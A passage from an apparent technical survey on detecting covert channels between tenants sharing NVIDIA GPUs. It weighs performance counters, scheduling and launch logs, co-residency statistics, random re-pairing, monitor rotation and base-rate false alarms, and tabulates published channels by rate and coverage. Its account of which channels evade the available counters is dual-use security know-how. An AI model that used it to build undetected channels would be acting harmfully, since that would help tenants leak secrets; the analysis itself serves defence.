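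Suppose a cache channel similar to the synchronised Kepler one ran on a single SM of an H100. DCGM counts an SM as active whenever it holds at least one warp, even if that warp is only waiting for memory. The sender and receiver both stay on the SM for the whole message, so DCGM reports the same activity whether the sender transmits a 0 or a 1. The channel adds 1/132, or about 0.8 percentage points, to the GPU's average activity if the SM would otherwise have been idle, and nothing if another kernel was already running there.

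The other DCGM metrics would not help much. When the receiver misses in the cache, the data probably comes from the next cache level, so main-memory activity would barely change. A channel over the special function units would be just as hard to detect, because DCGM's standard metrics don't cover those units.

CUPTI measures the conflicts more directly because it can count cache misses. An average or total over all SMs would hide a channel on a single SM, so the operator should record the highest value on any SM wherever the hardware allows it. Ordinary kernels also load SMs unevenly, so the operator would still need to find out what caused a high maximum.

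In the Kepler channel, the receiver has to wait for its constants whenever the sender evicts them from the cache, and CUPTI's warp sampling has a category for warps that are waiting for constants. But a program that reads a large table of constants would also wait for them, and the operator can't tell the two apart without a record of whose data replaced the constants.

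## What can scheduling records reveal?

If the counters don't show which program delayed another, an operator can still check the scheduling records for pairs of jobs that share a GPU suspiciously often or launch kernels at synchronized times.

The approach comes from rules for government computers. *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), known as the Orange Book, graded systems by how well they protected classified data. From class B2 upwards, a system had to be able to audit events that programs might use for a covert storage channel, in which one program writes to a storage location and another reads it. Class B3 added immediate warnings when suspicious events accumulated. No class required systems to audit timing channels, such as contention on a GPU, in which the receiver reads the message from changes in response time.

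The Orange Book also suggested treating channel speeds above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and speeds below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It said that systems should, wherever possible, be able to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second. The first Kepler cache channel ran at 42 kilobits per second, 420 times the threshold for high.

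The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) acknowledged that no specific policy justified the lower two marks, and argued that the limit should depend on the secret. In one of its examples, a system processes 10,000 satellite images. A channel of 10,000 bits per second takes more than three minutes to leak one image, so it leaks less than 0.2 per cent of them in an hour. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes.

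The guide also acknowledged the limits of auditing. The rules required only the ability to audit, so an operator could leave auditing off. The records can't show what a message contained, since the sender can encrypt it, and an auditor usually can't tell a message from noise. The guide described auditing as impractical for timing channels through shared hardware such as a memory bus. A GPU operator therefore has to log indirect evidence, mainly job placements and kernel launches.

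### Which events an operator can log

A cluster scheduler assigns jobs to machines and must track which GPU or MIG instance each job receives and when the job starts and ends. The operator can use this information to build a record of co-residency. The record is small, and tenants can't easily tamper with it because the scheduler runs outside their programs.

Recording kernel launches requires a more detailed log. *ARGUS* (2026), which diagnoses slow training jobs on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, shows that such a log is feasible at scale. It continuously records each kernel's name, launch time, duration and stream. However, it collects this data from inside the training process, so a malicious tenant could interfere with it, as they could with range profiling.

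Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues (2024), in *Guardian*, built a system that would make a launch log harder to avoid. Programs use Guardian's library in place of NVIDIA's. The library intercepts every memory allocation, copy and kernel launch and forwards it to a manager process, which alone has access to the GPU. The team designed this to stop tenants from reading or overwriting each other's memory, and left contention and side channels out of scope. But the manager could also record each launch's tenant, kernel and time. Machine-learning programs ran 9 per cent slower on average under Guardian than under ordinary CUDA, and logging would slow them further. These programs launch billions of kernels, and a log that used 50 bytes per launch would take up 50 gigabytes for every billion launches.

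The driver sits below these libraries and handles work from every tenant. *gpu_ext* (2025) adds hooks to the driver because software inside one program can't observe other tenants, and monitoring on the CPU side misses events on the GPU. The hooks are meant to improve performance, but an operator could probably also use them for an audit. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) cites earlier work that examined the driver's state for signs of malicious GPU activity.

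The GPU's hardware makes some scheduling decisions itself. Kim, Lim and colleagues explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that the driver only keeps a list of programs with work waiting, and a hardware scheduler picks which one runs next. The hardware also places thread blocks on SMs and chooses which warp goes next. These choices normally leave no log entry, so if the records show that two kernels overlapped on an H100, the operator still doesn't know whether they shared any of its 132 SMs.

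Probes, which are small pieces of code that record times or other data while a kernel runs, can recover some of the missing detail. *Xtrace* (2026) uses them on large kernels that combine many steps and are hard to analyse with ordinary counters. *WarpGuard* (2026) records the path a program takes through its code, with one entry per warp instead of one per thread, which reduces the data by a factor of up to 32. But probes take time to run, so they may disturb the contention the operator wants to study.

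### What the order of turns reveals

*Analysis and Detection of Cache-Based Exploits* (Vateva-Gurova, 2020) tested how well a scheduling log predicts the success of a covert channel. The experiments used an ordinary CPU and a channel through the small cache of a single core. The sender and receiver took turns on the core, and if a third program ran between them, it was likely to overwrite the sender's pattern in the cache.

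An investigator can replay the scheduling log and count how often the receiver ran directly after the sender. Suppose the turns were sender, receiver, other, sender, other, receiver, sender, receiver. The receiver ran directly after two of the sender's three turns, so about two bits could have arrived.

Vateva-Gurova sent 1,200 bits in each run and made 100 runs at each level of background load. The table gives averages per run. The correlation measures how closely the number of back-to-back turns in a run tracked the number of bits that arrived correctly.

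| Background load per core | Back-to-back turns | Bits received correctly | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,199 | 1,189 | Not given |
| 40% | 1,138 | 934 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 905 | 534 | 0.44 |

At the higher load, other programs often interrupted the sender or receiver while a bit was being transferred, so a back-to-back turn was less likely to mean a successful transfer. The log was least informative on the busiest machine, which limits its usefulness because shared GPUs are usually busy.

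Vateva-Gurova considered it infeasible to count turns for every pair of programs, so the investigator first needs a suspect. One way to find a suspect is to look for programs that keep giving up the processor voluntarily, as the sender and receiver did to let each other run. The log contained about 20,000 such waits per run with a similar attack running, and at most 16 in 100 runs without it. However, the comparison used an artificial load, and many ordinary programs also wait often. A sender and receiver that take turns another way might not wait so much.

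The operator would need a log of the hardware scheduler's decisions to repeat this analysis on a time-sliced GPU. The method counts turns, so it makes little sense under MPS, where processes don't take turns.

### A channel through the time slices

The length of a turn can also carry information. Kim and colleagues found that three NVIDIA desktop cards (an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090) ran a program for at most about 2 milliseconds before switching to another. Their spy program repeatedly launched a kernel that ran an empty loop for 2.5 milliseconds. This was slightly too long for one turn, so the GPU had to run the victim program in the middle. If the victim used 0.5 milliseconds, the spy's kernel took about 3.2 milliseconds, including 0.2 milliseconds of overhead.

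The team used the sequence of these times to identify which of 20 neural networks the victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4 per cent. The score fell to 73.7 per cent when other programs were also using the GPU. MPS removed the time slices between two CUDA programs but not between a CUDA program and a graphics program.

This was a side channel, but two colluding programs could presumably use the same effect to communicate. Suppose the sender runs for 0.5 milliseconds to send a 0 and for 2 milliseconds to send a 1. The receiver's kernel would take about 3.2 milliseconds for a 0 and 4.7 milliseconds for a 1, which allows roughly 250 bits per second if the timing is perfect. That is slow for a GPU channel but well above the Orange Book's threshold of 100 bits per second.

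Kim and colleagues expect detectors based on hardware counters to miss their attack, because its empty loop hardly touches the caches or memory. A launch log is more promising because the spy launches the same tiny kernel hundreds of times a second, always with the same amount of work. The team notes that browsers and deep-learning programs don't behave like this. If the log's kernel durations include time when other programs are running, they would also rise and fall with the sender's activity.

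### Launching in step

An operator can look for channels that launch a new kernel for every bit by comparing two customers' launch times. Suppose each customer launches 1,000 kernels a second, and the operator counts a match whenever the second customer launches within 10 microseconds before or after the first. If the launches are unrelated, each has about a 2 per cent chance (1,000 × 0.00002) of matching, which gives about 20 matches a second. A pair that launches together for every bit would produce close to 1,000.

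The operator can check the result by shifting one customer's log by a few seconds and counting the matches again. If the count falls to about 20, the original high count came from the programs being in step, not merely from how often they launch kernels. Trying several shifts helps, because many AI programs launch kernels in regular cycles and could line up again by accident.

The log should record when each program requested a kernel launch, not when the kernel started. Under time slicing, one program's kernels often start just after another's slice ends, so start times can make innocent programs appear coordinated.

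Programs can also launch kernels at the same times for legitimate reasons. For example, two services may respond to the same user requests, or two jobs may be parts of one training run. The method also fails against the synchronised Kepler channel, which launches each kernel only once.

### How often should two jobs meet?

Co-residency records still cover such a channel, since the two programs have to share a GPU. To decide whether a pair shares one too often, the operator needs to know how often it would do so by chance.

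Suppose a cluster runs 1,000 jobs on 500 GPUs, two to a GPU, and shuffles them at random every hour. A given job has 999 possible partners, so the chance that it meets one particular job in a given hour is 1/999, or about 0.1 per cent. The chance that they meet in three particular hours in a row is (1/999)³, about one in a billion. But an audit covers a whole day and doesn't care which hours they were. The chance of exactly $k$ meetings in 24 hours is

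$$P(k)=\binom{24}{k}\left(\frac{1}{999}\right)^k\left(\frac{998}{999}\right)^{24-k}$$

The cluster contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs, so even rare coincidences happen to somebody.

| Meetings in one day | Chance for one given pair | Expected number of pairs in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 2.4% | 11,900 |
| At least 2 | 0.027% | 136 |
| At least 3 | 0.0002% | 1 |
| At least 4 | 0.000001% | 0.005 |

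Three meetings would be strong evidence against two jobs that the operator already suspected for another reason. Three meetings would be weak evidence if the operator found the pair by searching the whole log, because about one innocent pair a day meets that often. Four meetings would occur by chance only about once in six months. The threshold also has to rise with the length of the record, because over 30 days about 18,000 innocent pairs would meet at least three times.

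Real clusters don't place jobs at random, and autoscaled services are a particular problem. These services add copies of themselves when demand rises and remove them when it falls. If two customers each run 50 copies among the 1,000 jobs, random placement alone would put them on the same GPU about 50 × 50 / 999, or 2.5, times an hour. That is about 60 times a day for customers who may be unconnected.

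Their copies may also start at the same time, for instance when both services get busy in the morning. The scheduler then places them on whichever GPUs are free, so they share a GPU more often than the calculation predicts. A better comparison would be to replay the day's placements many times, each time swapping customer names among jobs of similar size that started at about the same time. A pair would stand out only if it shared a GPU much more often in the actual schedule than in nearly all the replays.

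Repeated GPU sharing is a weak criterion for detecting leaks of short secrets, though. The fastest Kepler channel can send a 128-bit key in about 30 microseconds, so sharing a GPU once is enough. A colluding pair could also use autoscaling to arrange this. If each runs 50 copies, the chance that at least one sender shares a GPU with a receiver in any given hour is above 90 per cent.

### Random re-pairing

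An operator could also shuffle jobs so that no pair stays together for long. In the 1,000-job cluster, two particular jobs would share a GPU for an average of one hour in every 999, or about once every 42 days. A secret that expires within a day would be fairly safe from a single sender and receiver, because they would have only a 2.4 per cent chance of sharing a GPU before it expires.

For longer-lived secrets, the benefit depends on the channel's speed. The first Kepler cache channel's average rate over the whole period would fall from 42 kilobits to 42 bits per second, which is below the Orange Book's "high" mark. Han and Talbot's H100 channel would still average 44,000 bits per second and could send about 20 gigabytes during the one hour of GPU sharing.

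No published study seems to have tested random re-pairing against GPU covert channels. The nearest evidence is another experiment by Vateva-Gurova, which put the sender and receiver in separate virtual machines on a CPU. When both machines had to use the same core, 38 per cent of the bits were wrong or unreadable, compared with 97 per cent when the system could move the machines between cores to balance the load. This channel depended on sharing one core's cache, so moving either machine broke it. To get the same effect on every shared cache, a GPU operator would have to move jobs between whole GPUs, and each move would interrupt the job.

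The National Computer Security Center described a stricter, non-random alternative for computers with several processors, a special mode in which only programs with the same security level could run at the same time. On a GPU cluster, that would mean letting customers share a chip only with others in the same trust group. How much processing capacity goes unused depends on the mix of jobs. If every waiting program had a different level, all processors but one would be idle.

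Re-pairing can also help investigate a pair the audit has flagged. The operator could run each program beside a series of others and then run the two together again. If the suspected receiver's cache misses rose sharply only when it ran beside the suspected sender, that would be much stronger evidence than how often the two had run together. But two innocent programs that use the same part of the cache might produce the same result, and a pair designed to avoid detection might stop signalling once the operator separated them.

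## Which channels use hardware that no counter watches?

An operator learns little from testing a suspicious pair of programs if the monitor measures the wrong part of the machine, and researchers keep finding new parts that can carry a message. Han and Talbot argue that a defence's coverage can be judged only against known channels, and they call anything else a hardware unit does "untested, not safe".

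Six papers published between 2023 and November 2026 describe channels that can be checked against the available counters. The channels use twelve resources in total, ranging from the chip's temperature to the host computer's memory. None of the papers reports running a detector against its channels.

### Readings open to every user

A GPU heats up under load and cools when idle. *The First Concept and Real-world Deployment of a GPU-based Thermal Covert Channel* (González-Gómez, Cordero-Zuñiga and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to send messages using these temperature changes. The sender varies the GPU's load, and the receiver reads the chip's temperature sensor. The channel reached 1.38 bits per second on a PC with a GeForce RTX 2070 and 8.75 bits per second on a Jetson TX2, a small embedded computer with a built-in GPU. At most 1.5 per cent of 12-bit packets contained errors.

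The team argues, but did not test, that the channel evades existing detectors. Earlier detectors for thermal channels analyse the temperature and activity of CPUs, whereas this sender heats the GPU. The sender does not disguise the signal, and an operator can read the same sensor as the receiver, so the older analysis might also work on GPU temperatures. At ten readings a second, the rate Benda and colleagues used for their coarse measurements, an operator would get about seven readings per bit on the PC but barely more than one on the Jetson.

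González-Gómez and colleagues also propose a countermeasure that adjusts the GPU's clock frequency. Every five milliseconds, it slows the clock by one step if the chip is warmer than normal and otherwise speeds it up by one. This corrupted about 78 per cent of packets. An older method, which switches the clock between fast and slow on a fixed cycle, corrupted up to 98 per cent.

The new method slowed four benchmark programs on the PC by less than 10 per cent on average, less than half the slowdown from the older method's mildest setting. On the Jetson, that setting slowed programs by about 70 per cent, and the new method slowed them even more. All programs on a GPU share its clock, so innocent customers' programs would slow down too. The countermeasure is meant to run only while a channel is active, so the operator would still need a detector to switch it on.

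In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues built channels through four more resources that any user can check. One is the clock frequency of the GPU's memory, which rises when a program starts computing and falls when the GPU goes idle. The others are the video encoder, the video decoder and the JPEG engine, separate units for compressing or unpacking video and images. MPS leaves these engines shared. The sender gives an engine work or leaves it idle, and the receiver checks how busy it is.

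Covert channels through the memory clock and the video encoder each carried 0.5 bits per second, and those through the video decoder and the JPEG engine each carried about 2. For all four, the receiver used NVIDIA's management library, NVML, which reports the state of a GPU without requiring administrator rights, so NVIDIA's restriction on performance counters doesn't stop the receiver.

So the operator has a documented reading for each of these resources, and the channels are slow enough for ordinary monitoring. The memory-clock channel would also probably fail on a busy GPU, because even an empty kernel raises the frequency and other customers' work would keep it high, hiding the message. The team tested this channel on a desktop RTX 3080 rather than a data-centre card.

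These channels are harder to detect by other means. CC-Hunter's approach would miss them because, like the counter-based channel in *NVBleed*, they don't rely on contention. The receiver launches no kernels, so a record of GPU jobs would list only the sender. The operator could log which programs query the management library, but harmless monitoring tools also query it several times a second.

Blocking customers from making these queries would be simpler than detecting their misuse, but it might not close the channels through the media engines. Miao and colleagues found that two video-encoding jobs each took twice as long when they ran together, so a receiver might still detect the sender by timing its own work.

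### Links between chips

A GPU exchanges data with the rest of the computer over a connection called PCIe. MIG gives each instance its own media engines but doesn't divide the PCIe bandwidth. Miao and colleagues used contention for that bandwidth to send 6.8 kilobits per second between two MIG instances of an A100, with an error rate of 3.3 per cent.

NVML can report PCIe traffic, but each reading covers 20 milliseconds, enough time for the channel to send 136 bits. The team found this too slow for a fast receiver and instead measured how long data transfers took. An operator relying on the same NVML readings would see that traffic had increased, but not the individual bits.

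The NVLink connection between GPUs has better counters, and Zhang and colleagues list 14 of them in CUPTI. Besides the counter-based channel in *NVBleed*, they built a contention channel, in which the sender's transfers slow the receiver's. It reached 70.59 kilobits per second with 4.78 per cent errors between two V100s on Google's cloud, and 60.71 kilobits per second with 1.86 per cent errors between two P100s on a local server.

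The NVLink counters would register this traffic because they count the data that crosses the link, but there is very little of it. In the fastest version, both programs moved 256 bytes per transfer. If half the bits are 1s, that is about 27 megabytes per second, less than 0.05 per cent of the 75 gigabytes per second that the three links between the V100s can carry. A threshold on total traffic would miss it. A detector would have to look for many tiny transfers at a steady pace, and some legitimate programs may produce those too.

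Slow counter reads are another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues' counter-based channel reached only 1.88 kilobits per second on the same cloud machine, mainly because reading the counters through CUPTI took so long. A monitor working at that rate would get one reading for about every 38 bits sent over the contention channel.

The team suggests watching for abnormal NVLink activity but did not test this. They add that GPUGuard mainly protects programs on a single GPU, and that NVLink hardware can't be partitioned as GPUGuard's defence requires.

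### Memory outside the GPU

Two GPUs with no link between them can still compete for the computer's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, used this competition to send a 512-bit test message at 20 bits per second without errors. The bit error rate rose to 0.5 per cent at 50 bits per second and to about 9 per cent at 100.

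The sender alternates between writing to main memory and pausing, while the receiver times its own reads from the other GPU. Song and colleagues could read PCIe traffic with NVIDIA's standard command-line tool, so an operator could probably see the sender's bursts. At 20 bits per second, each bit lasts 50 milliseconds, long enough for two full NVML readings.

But the amount of traffic is a poor measure of this channel. When a program wrote 4 gigabytes per second to a small region of memory, the other GPU's reads took about as long as when the program was idle. The same traffic spread over a large region delayed each read by about 80 nanoseconds. Song and colleagues attribute this to the unit that translates the memory addresses GPUs use. Its cache holds a limited number of translations, and the unit has to fetch any others from main memory. The delay disappeared when the team turned translation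 off and returned when they turned it back on.

A monitor would therefore need to count translations fetched from memory. These fetches happen outside both GPUs, so a monitor that reads only GPU counters would miss them. Song and colleagues inferred the fetches from timing and did not name a counter for them.

For this channel, the operator may not need a detector. On a server with two processors, each with its own memory controller, activity on the receiver's controller delayed its reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for activity on the other controller. Placing customers who don't trust each other on separate controllers would remove nearly all the signal, although the team did not measure how this would affect performance.

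### Inside a streaming multiprocessor

The fastest of the recent channels stay within the SM, the part of the GPU that earlier detectors were designed to monitor. Han and Talbot's channels use two steps of an L1 cache read. The SM first performs a tag lookup to check whether the cache holds the requested lines. It then reads the data from 32 storage banks, where requests for different words in the same bank are served one at a time. The sender signals by keeping one of these steps busy or leaving it free. Both channels ran under MPS with error rates below 1 per cent.

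| GPU | Tag lookup | Bank access |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20.0 Mb/s | 11.4 Mb/s |
| A100 | 27.0 Mb/s | 18.0 Mb/s |
| H100 | 44.0 Mb/s | 29.3 Mb/s |

A cache-miss counter, the obvious choice for detecting the Kepler cache channel, should hardly register either of these channels, because their delays arise even when all the data is already in the cache.

NVIDIA's kernel-measurement tool reports bank conflicts, though perhaps not under MPS, for which NVIDIA doesn't support range profiling. Han and Talbot name no counter for tag lookups, and worked out how the lookup units behave by timing carefully chosen reads. NVIDIA may offer a suitable counter, but nobody seems to have shown that it would reveal the channel.

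### Counters that serve another purpose

*PAGE404* describes a covert channel that uses access counters, which are hardware counters that can't be used as performance counters. The attack targets NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU and lets the GPU read the CPU's memory directly. The access counters track how often the GPU uses each region of that memory. When a count reaches a threshold, 256 by default, the hardware notifies the driver, which moves the page (a 64-kilobyte block of data) into the GPU's own memory. This is called page migration.

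Access counters only control where data goes, unlike performance counters, which are used to measure programs. The GH200 has 256 access counters, and all MIG instances share them. If one program's activity takes over a counter that another program was using, the second program loses its count and its page does not move. The sender in the covert channel uses this to control whether the receiver's page moves.

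This channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, and a parallel version reached 15,500 with an error rate of about 5 per cent. *PAGE404* also presents a channel that varies how long the driver takes to move a page. It reached 8,100 bits per second with an error rate of 4 per cent, but only about half the attempts succeeded.

The paper identifies no performance counter that records when one program takes over another's access counter. An operator may be able to detect this by logging each customer's migrations in the driver. On the GH200, customers with separate MIG instances run in containers that share one driver, and this driver carries out every migration. If half the bits are 0s, the first channel would cause about 4,250 migrations, or roughly 280 megabytes of data, a second. But migration is meant for programs with large amounts of data in CPU memory,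 so many innocent programs would also cause frequent migrations.

The team would prefer to give each MIG instance its own access counters. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it didn't consider them a security issue, partly because the leakage was coarse.

### Coverage so far

In the table, "none named" means the paper describing the channel names no measurement of the contention itself. NVIDIA may have one that the paper doesn't mention. The last column covers published tests against the specific channel.

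| Shared resource | Sharing mode | Highest reported rate | Documented counter or reading | Detector tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU temperature | Programs on one computer | 8.75 b/s | Temperature sensor | None found |
| Memory clock | MPS | 0.5 b/s | Current frequency | None found |
| Video encoder | MPS | 0.5 b/s | Utilisation | None found |
| Video decoder | MPS | 2 b/s | Utilisation | None found |
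| JPEG engine | MPS | 2 b/s | Utilisation | None found |
| PCIe | MIG | 6.8 kb/s | Traffic over 20 ms | None found |
| NVLink | Separate GPUs | 70.59 kb/s | 14 CUPTI counters | None found |
| L1 banks | MPS | 29.3 Mb/s | Bank conflicts | None found |
| L1 tag lookup | MPS | 44.0 Mb/s | None named | None found |
| Access counters | MIG | 15.5 kb/s | None named | None found |
| Driver's migration handling | MIG | 8.1 kb/s | None named | None found |
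| Main memory | Separate GPUs | 50 b/s | PCIe traffic only | None found |

Eight of the twelve resources have a reading that directly reflects their use. The slowest channels are the best covered, because a reading every fraction of a second is enough to follow them. For the faster channels, the available readings are too infrequent, measure traffic instead of delay, or may not work in the relevant sharing mode.

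### Choosing what to watch

Even if every resource had a good counter, an operator couldn't read them all at once and would have to choose a few or rotate among them.

Suppose a monitor can watch two resources at a time, like CC-Hunter's circuit. It rotates through the twelve resources in six pairs and spends a time $D$ on each pair. A transmission lasts for a time $L$ and starts at a random moment. The detector needs to watch the right resource for an uninterrupted time $w$ to recognise the signal. If either $D$ or $L$ is shorter than $w$, the detector can't succeed. Otherwise, the transmission can start as early as $L-w$ before a visit begins or as late as $w$ before it ends. With $n$ pairs, the chance of catching it is

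$$P=\min\left(1,\frac{D+L-2w}{nD}\right)$$

For example, the JPEG channel takes 64 seconds to send a 128-bit encryption key at 2 bits per second. If the detector must capture ten bits, $w$ is 5 seconds. With 20-second visits, the chance of capturing that many is (20 + 64 − 10) / 120, or about 62 per cent.

The next table applies the same calculation to other channels, under the generous assumptions that every resource has a perfect counter and that ten bits are always enough.

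| Channel | Time to send 128 bits | Caught with 1-second visits | Caught with 20-second visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag lookup, H100 | 2.9 microseconds | 17% | 17% |
| NVLink, V100 | 1.8 milliseconds | 17% | 17% |
| Access counters, 8.5 kb/s | 15 milliseconds | 17% | 17% |
| Main memory, 20 b/s | 6.4 seconds | 100% | 21% |
| JPEG engine | 64 seconds | 0% | 62% |
| Temperature, PC | 93 seconds | 0% | 82% |
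| Memory clock | 256 seconds | 0% | 100% |

During short visits to each resource, the monitor never observes ten bits from the slowest channels. Longer visits are enough to observe ten bits, but they leave each resource unwatched for 100 seconds at a time, so the monitor usually misses the main-memory channel. The length of the visits hardly matters for the three fastest channels, because they send the whole key in a moment and the monitor has a one-in-six chance of watching the right pair at that time.

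A detector that needs more data would miss more transmissions. COTSknight took up to 12.5 seconds to recognise a pair. A GPU detector that always took that long would miss every shorter transmission, and the NVLink channel can send about 880,000 bits in that time.

The operator can improve the odds by monitoring the slow channels separately. NVIDIA's management tools report temperature, memory clock, media-engine use and PCIe traffic, so a monitor could probably read them continuously without using the limited performance counters. That would leave six resources in three pairs and raise the chance of catching a short message to one in three. But the operator also has to cover older channels. Adding the constant cache, special function units, atomic units and L2 cache would make five pairs and lower the chance to one in five.

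Watching one pair permanently would catch every transmission there but miss all others. This makes sense if the operator has ruled out the other channels, for example by giving customers separate SMs. Otherwise, a sender that knows which pair is watched can use another resource. Rotating among the pairs leaves the sender no safe resource if the order is random enough that it can't predict which pair comes next.

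Rotation works better against a sender and receiver that communicate repeatedly. With six pairs of resources to rotate through and independent start times, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ short messages is $1-(5/6)^k$. This chance passes 50 per cent at the fourth message and 90 per cent at the thirteenth, by which time the sender could have leaked a dozen keys.

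## How many of the alarms would be false?

Even a monitor that measures the right part of the GPU can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Covert channels are presumably rare, so this can happen even if the detector flags only a small share of benign programs.

### From error rates to false alarms

Suppose a share $b$ of all pairs of programs are signalling. The detector flags a share $d$ of these pairs (its detection rate) and a share $f$ of the innocent ones (its false positive rate). Out of $N$ pairs, it raises $Nbd$ true alarms and $N(1-b)f$ false ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

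$$R=\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

which is a form of Bayes' theorem. $N$ cancels out, so a bigger cluster produces more alarms but the same proportion of real ones.

*GPUGuard* detected every attack in its tests and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of innocent cases. If one pair in 10,000 is signalling, a detector with these rates would raise one true alarm and about 850 false ones (9,999 × 0.085), so about 0.12 per cent of the alarms would be real. If each alarm took staff ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 142 hours.

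Half of the alarms are real when the rate of true alarms, $bd$, equals the rate of false alarms, $(1-b)f$. If detection is perfect and one pair in 10,000 is signalling, this requires a false positive rate of 1 in 9,999, or about 0.01 per cent. GPUGuard's rate is 850 times as high.

One in 10,000 is an assumption. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often cloud customers signal to each other through GPUs, and the true rate could be much lower. The table shows the share of alarms that would be real for a detector that catches every channel.

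| False positive rate | 1 pair in 100 signals | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 10.6% | 0.12% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 50% | 1% |

Laboratory tests tend to understate the share of alarms that would be false in practice, because they include about as many attacks as innocent runs. *ShadowScope* caught 96 per cent of attacks and flagged 9 per cent of normal runs in a test with equal numbers of each, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were real. At the same rates, if one run in 10,000 were an attack, about 0.1 per cent of alarms would be real.

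The share of alarms that are real depends much more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. If GPUGuard missed half of all channels, that share would fall only from 0.12 to 0.06 per cent. But if a stricter threshold halved the detection rate and also cut the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent, a third of the alarms would be real. Operators whose staff investigate every alarm should therefore set a high threshold, but a low one makes sense when the response is automatic and mild.

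*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site with 100,000 loggable events and two intrusions a day. Even if the software detected every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of all alarms would be real.

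Axelsson assumed that staff would tolerate at most 50 per cent false alarms. Research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would stop trusting the system before false alarms reached that level.

### Windows, kernels and pairs

The published false positive rates can't be compared directly because they are measured over different units. COTSknight's 6 per cent is the share of pairs of programs that crossed the threshold at any point while they ran. ShadowScope's 9 per cent is a share of program runs. The 0.6 per cent in Kimpson's experiment is the lowest of the three, but it is a share of five-second windows of text generation. A day contains 17,280 such windows, so a program that generated text all day would set off about 104 false alarms.

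If a detector makes $n$ independent judgements about an innocent pair, each with a false-alarm rate of $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-f)^n$. At a rate of 0.01 per cent per five-second window, that chance is 82 per cent over a day. A detector with this rate would therefore flag most innocent pairs every day if it judged each window separately, even though half of its alarms would be real if it judged each pair as a whole.

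To flag only one innocent pair in 10,000 per day, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 170 million windows. Even testing for that rate would be hard, because an operator would have to record about 500 million independent windows without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident of it. Recording them would take 82 years on one GPU, or a month on 1,000 GPUs.

Judging each kernel separately can produce even more false alarms. If a program launches 1,000 kernels a second, a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent per kernel produces a false alarm every ten seconds.

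The calculation for GPUGuard above treated 8.5 per cent as a rate per pair, but it may be a rate per window.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

An operator can reduce false alarms by acting only when several consecutive windows raise an alarm. If false alarms are independent between windows, the chance that $k$ particular windows in a row all raise one is $f^k$, where $f$ is the false-alarm rate per window. At a rate of 8.5 per cent, the chance for four windows is about 1 in 19,000.

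But errors are unlikely to be independent, since an innocent program that resembles a covert channel in one window will often still be running the same code in the next. The table compares independent errors with a hypothetical case in which each falsely flagged window has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. In both cases, 8.5 per cent of five-second windows are falsely flagged overall, and an unbroken run of flagged windows counts as one alarm.

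| Flagged windows required in a row | False alarms per innocent pair per day, independent errors | Same, with repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,344 | 147 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 107 |
| 8 | 0.00004 | 70 |

If errors are independent, the operator needs only eight windows to keep false alarms below one innocent pair in 10,000 per day. Repeated errors would raise the wait to 136 windows, or more than 11 minutes. The first Kepler cache channel could send about 29 million bits in that time.

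The 90 per cent figure is arbitrary, but an operator can measure the real figure by counting how often one false alarm follows another. ShadowScope already requires four mismatches in a row, and its 9 per cent rate is the rate with that rule applied.

A detector that waits also misses any message that ends too soon. If it recognises 90 per cent of a channel's windows, it has a 43 per cent chance of flagging eight given windows in a row. Requiring six flagged windows out of eight would miss fewer channels but let through more false alarms.

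In ordinary intrusion detection, acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise.

### Innocent programs that interfere with each other

Many false alarms would probably come from programs that compete for hardware in regular bursts. In *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper*, Elvinger, Strati and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of interference on an H100 and an RTX 3090, a desktop card. In most experiments, they ran a language model beside a small benchmark program that put a steady load on one part of the GPU, and timed how long the model took to generate each token (a word or part of a word).

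One of these benchmarks was a kernel that did little but sleep for about 10 milliseconds, and the team launched it again with every token. When Llama 3.1 8B ran beside it, the model's 90th-percentile time per token more than doubled, from 7.53 to 16.56 milliseconds.

The cause was a shortage of registers, the small, fast storage that holds the values a thread is working on. Each SM has 65,536 of them, and the sleeping kernel occupied 2,048. One of the model's kernels needed 64,512 for a single block, so it had to wait until the sleeping kernel finished. The model stalled and recovered repeatedly, like the receiver in a covert channel.

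The team also measured interference over caches, memory and warp schedulers:

| Program | What ran beside it | Contested resource | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sleeping kernel | Registers | 2.2× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Data copying on other SMs | L2 cache and memory bandwidth | Up to 1.3× |
| Data copying | A second copy of itself on other SMs | Space in the L2 cache | Up to 2.15× |
| Matrix multiplication | Conflicting accesses to shared memory | Shared memory bandwidth | Up to 3.75× |
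| Gemma 3 1B, a smaller language model | Arithmetic | Warp schedulers | Up to 2.1× |

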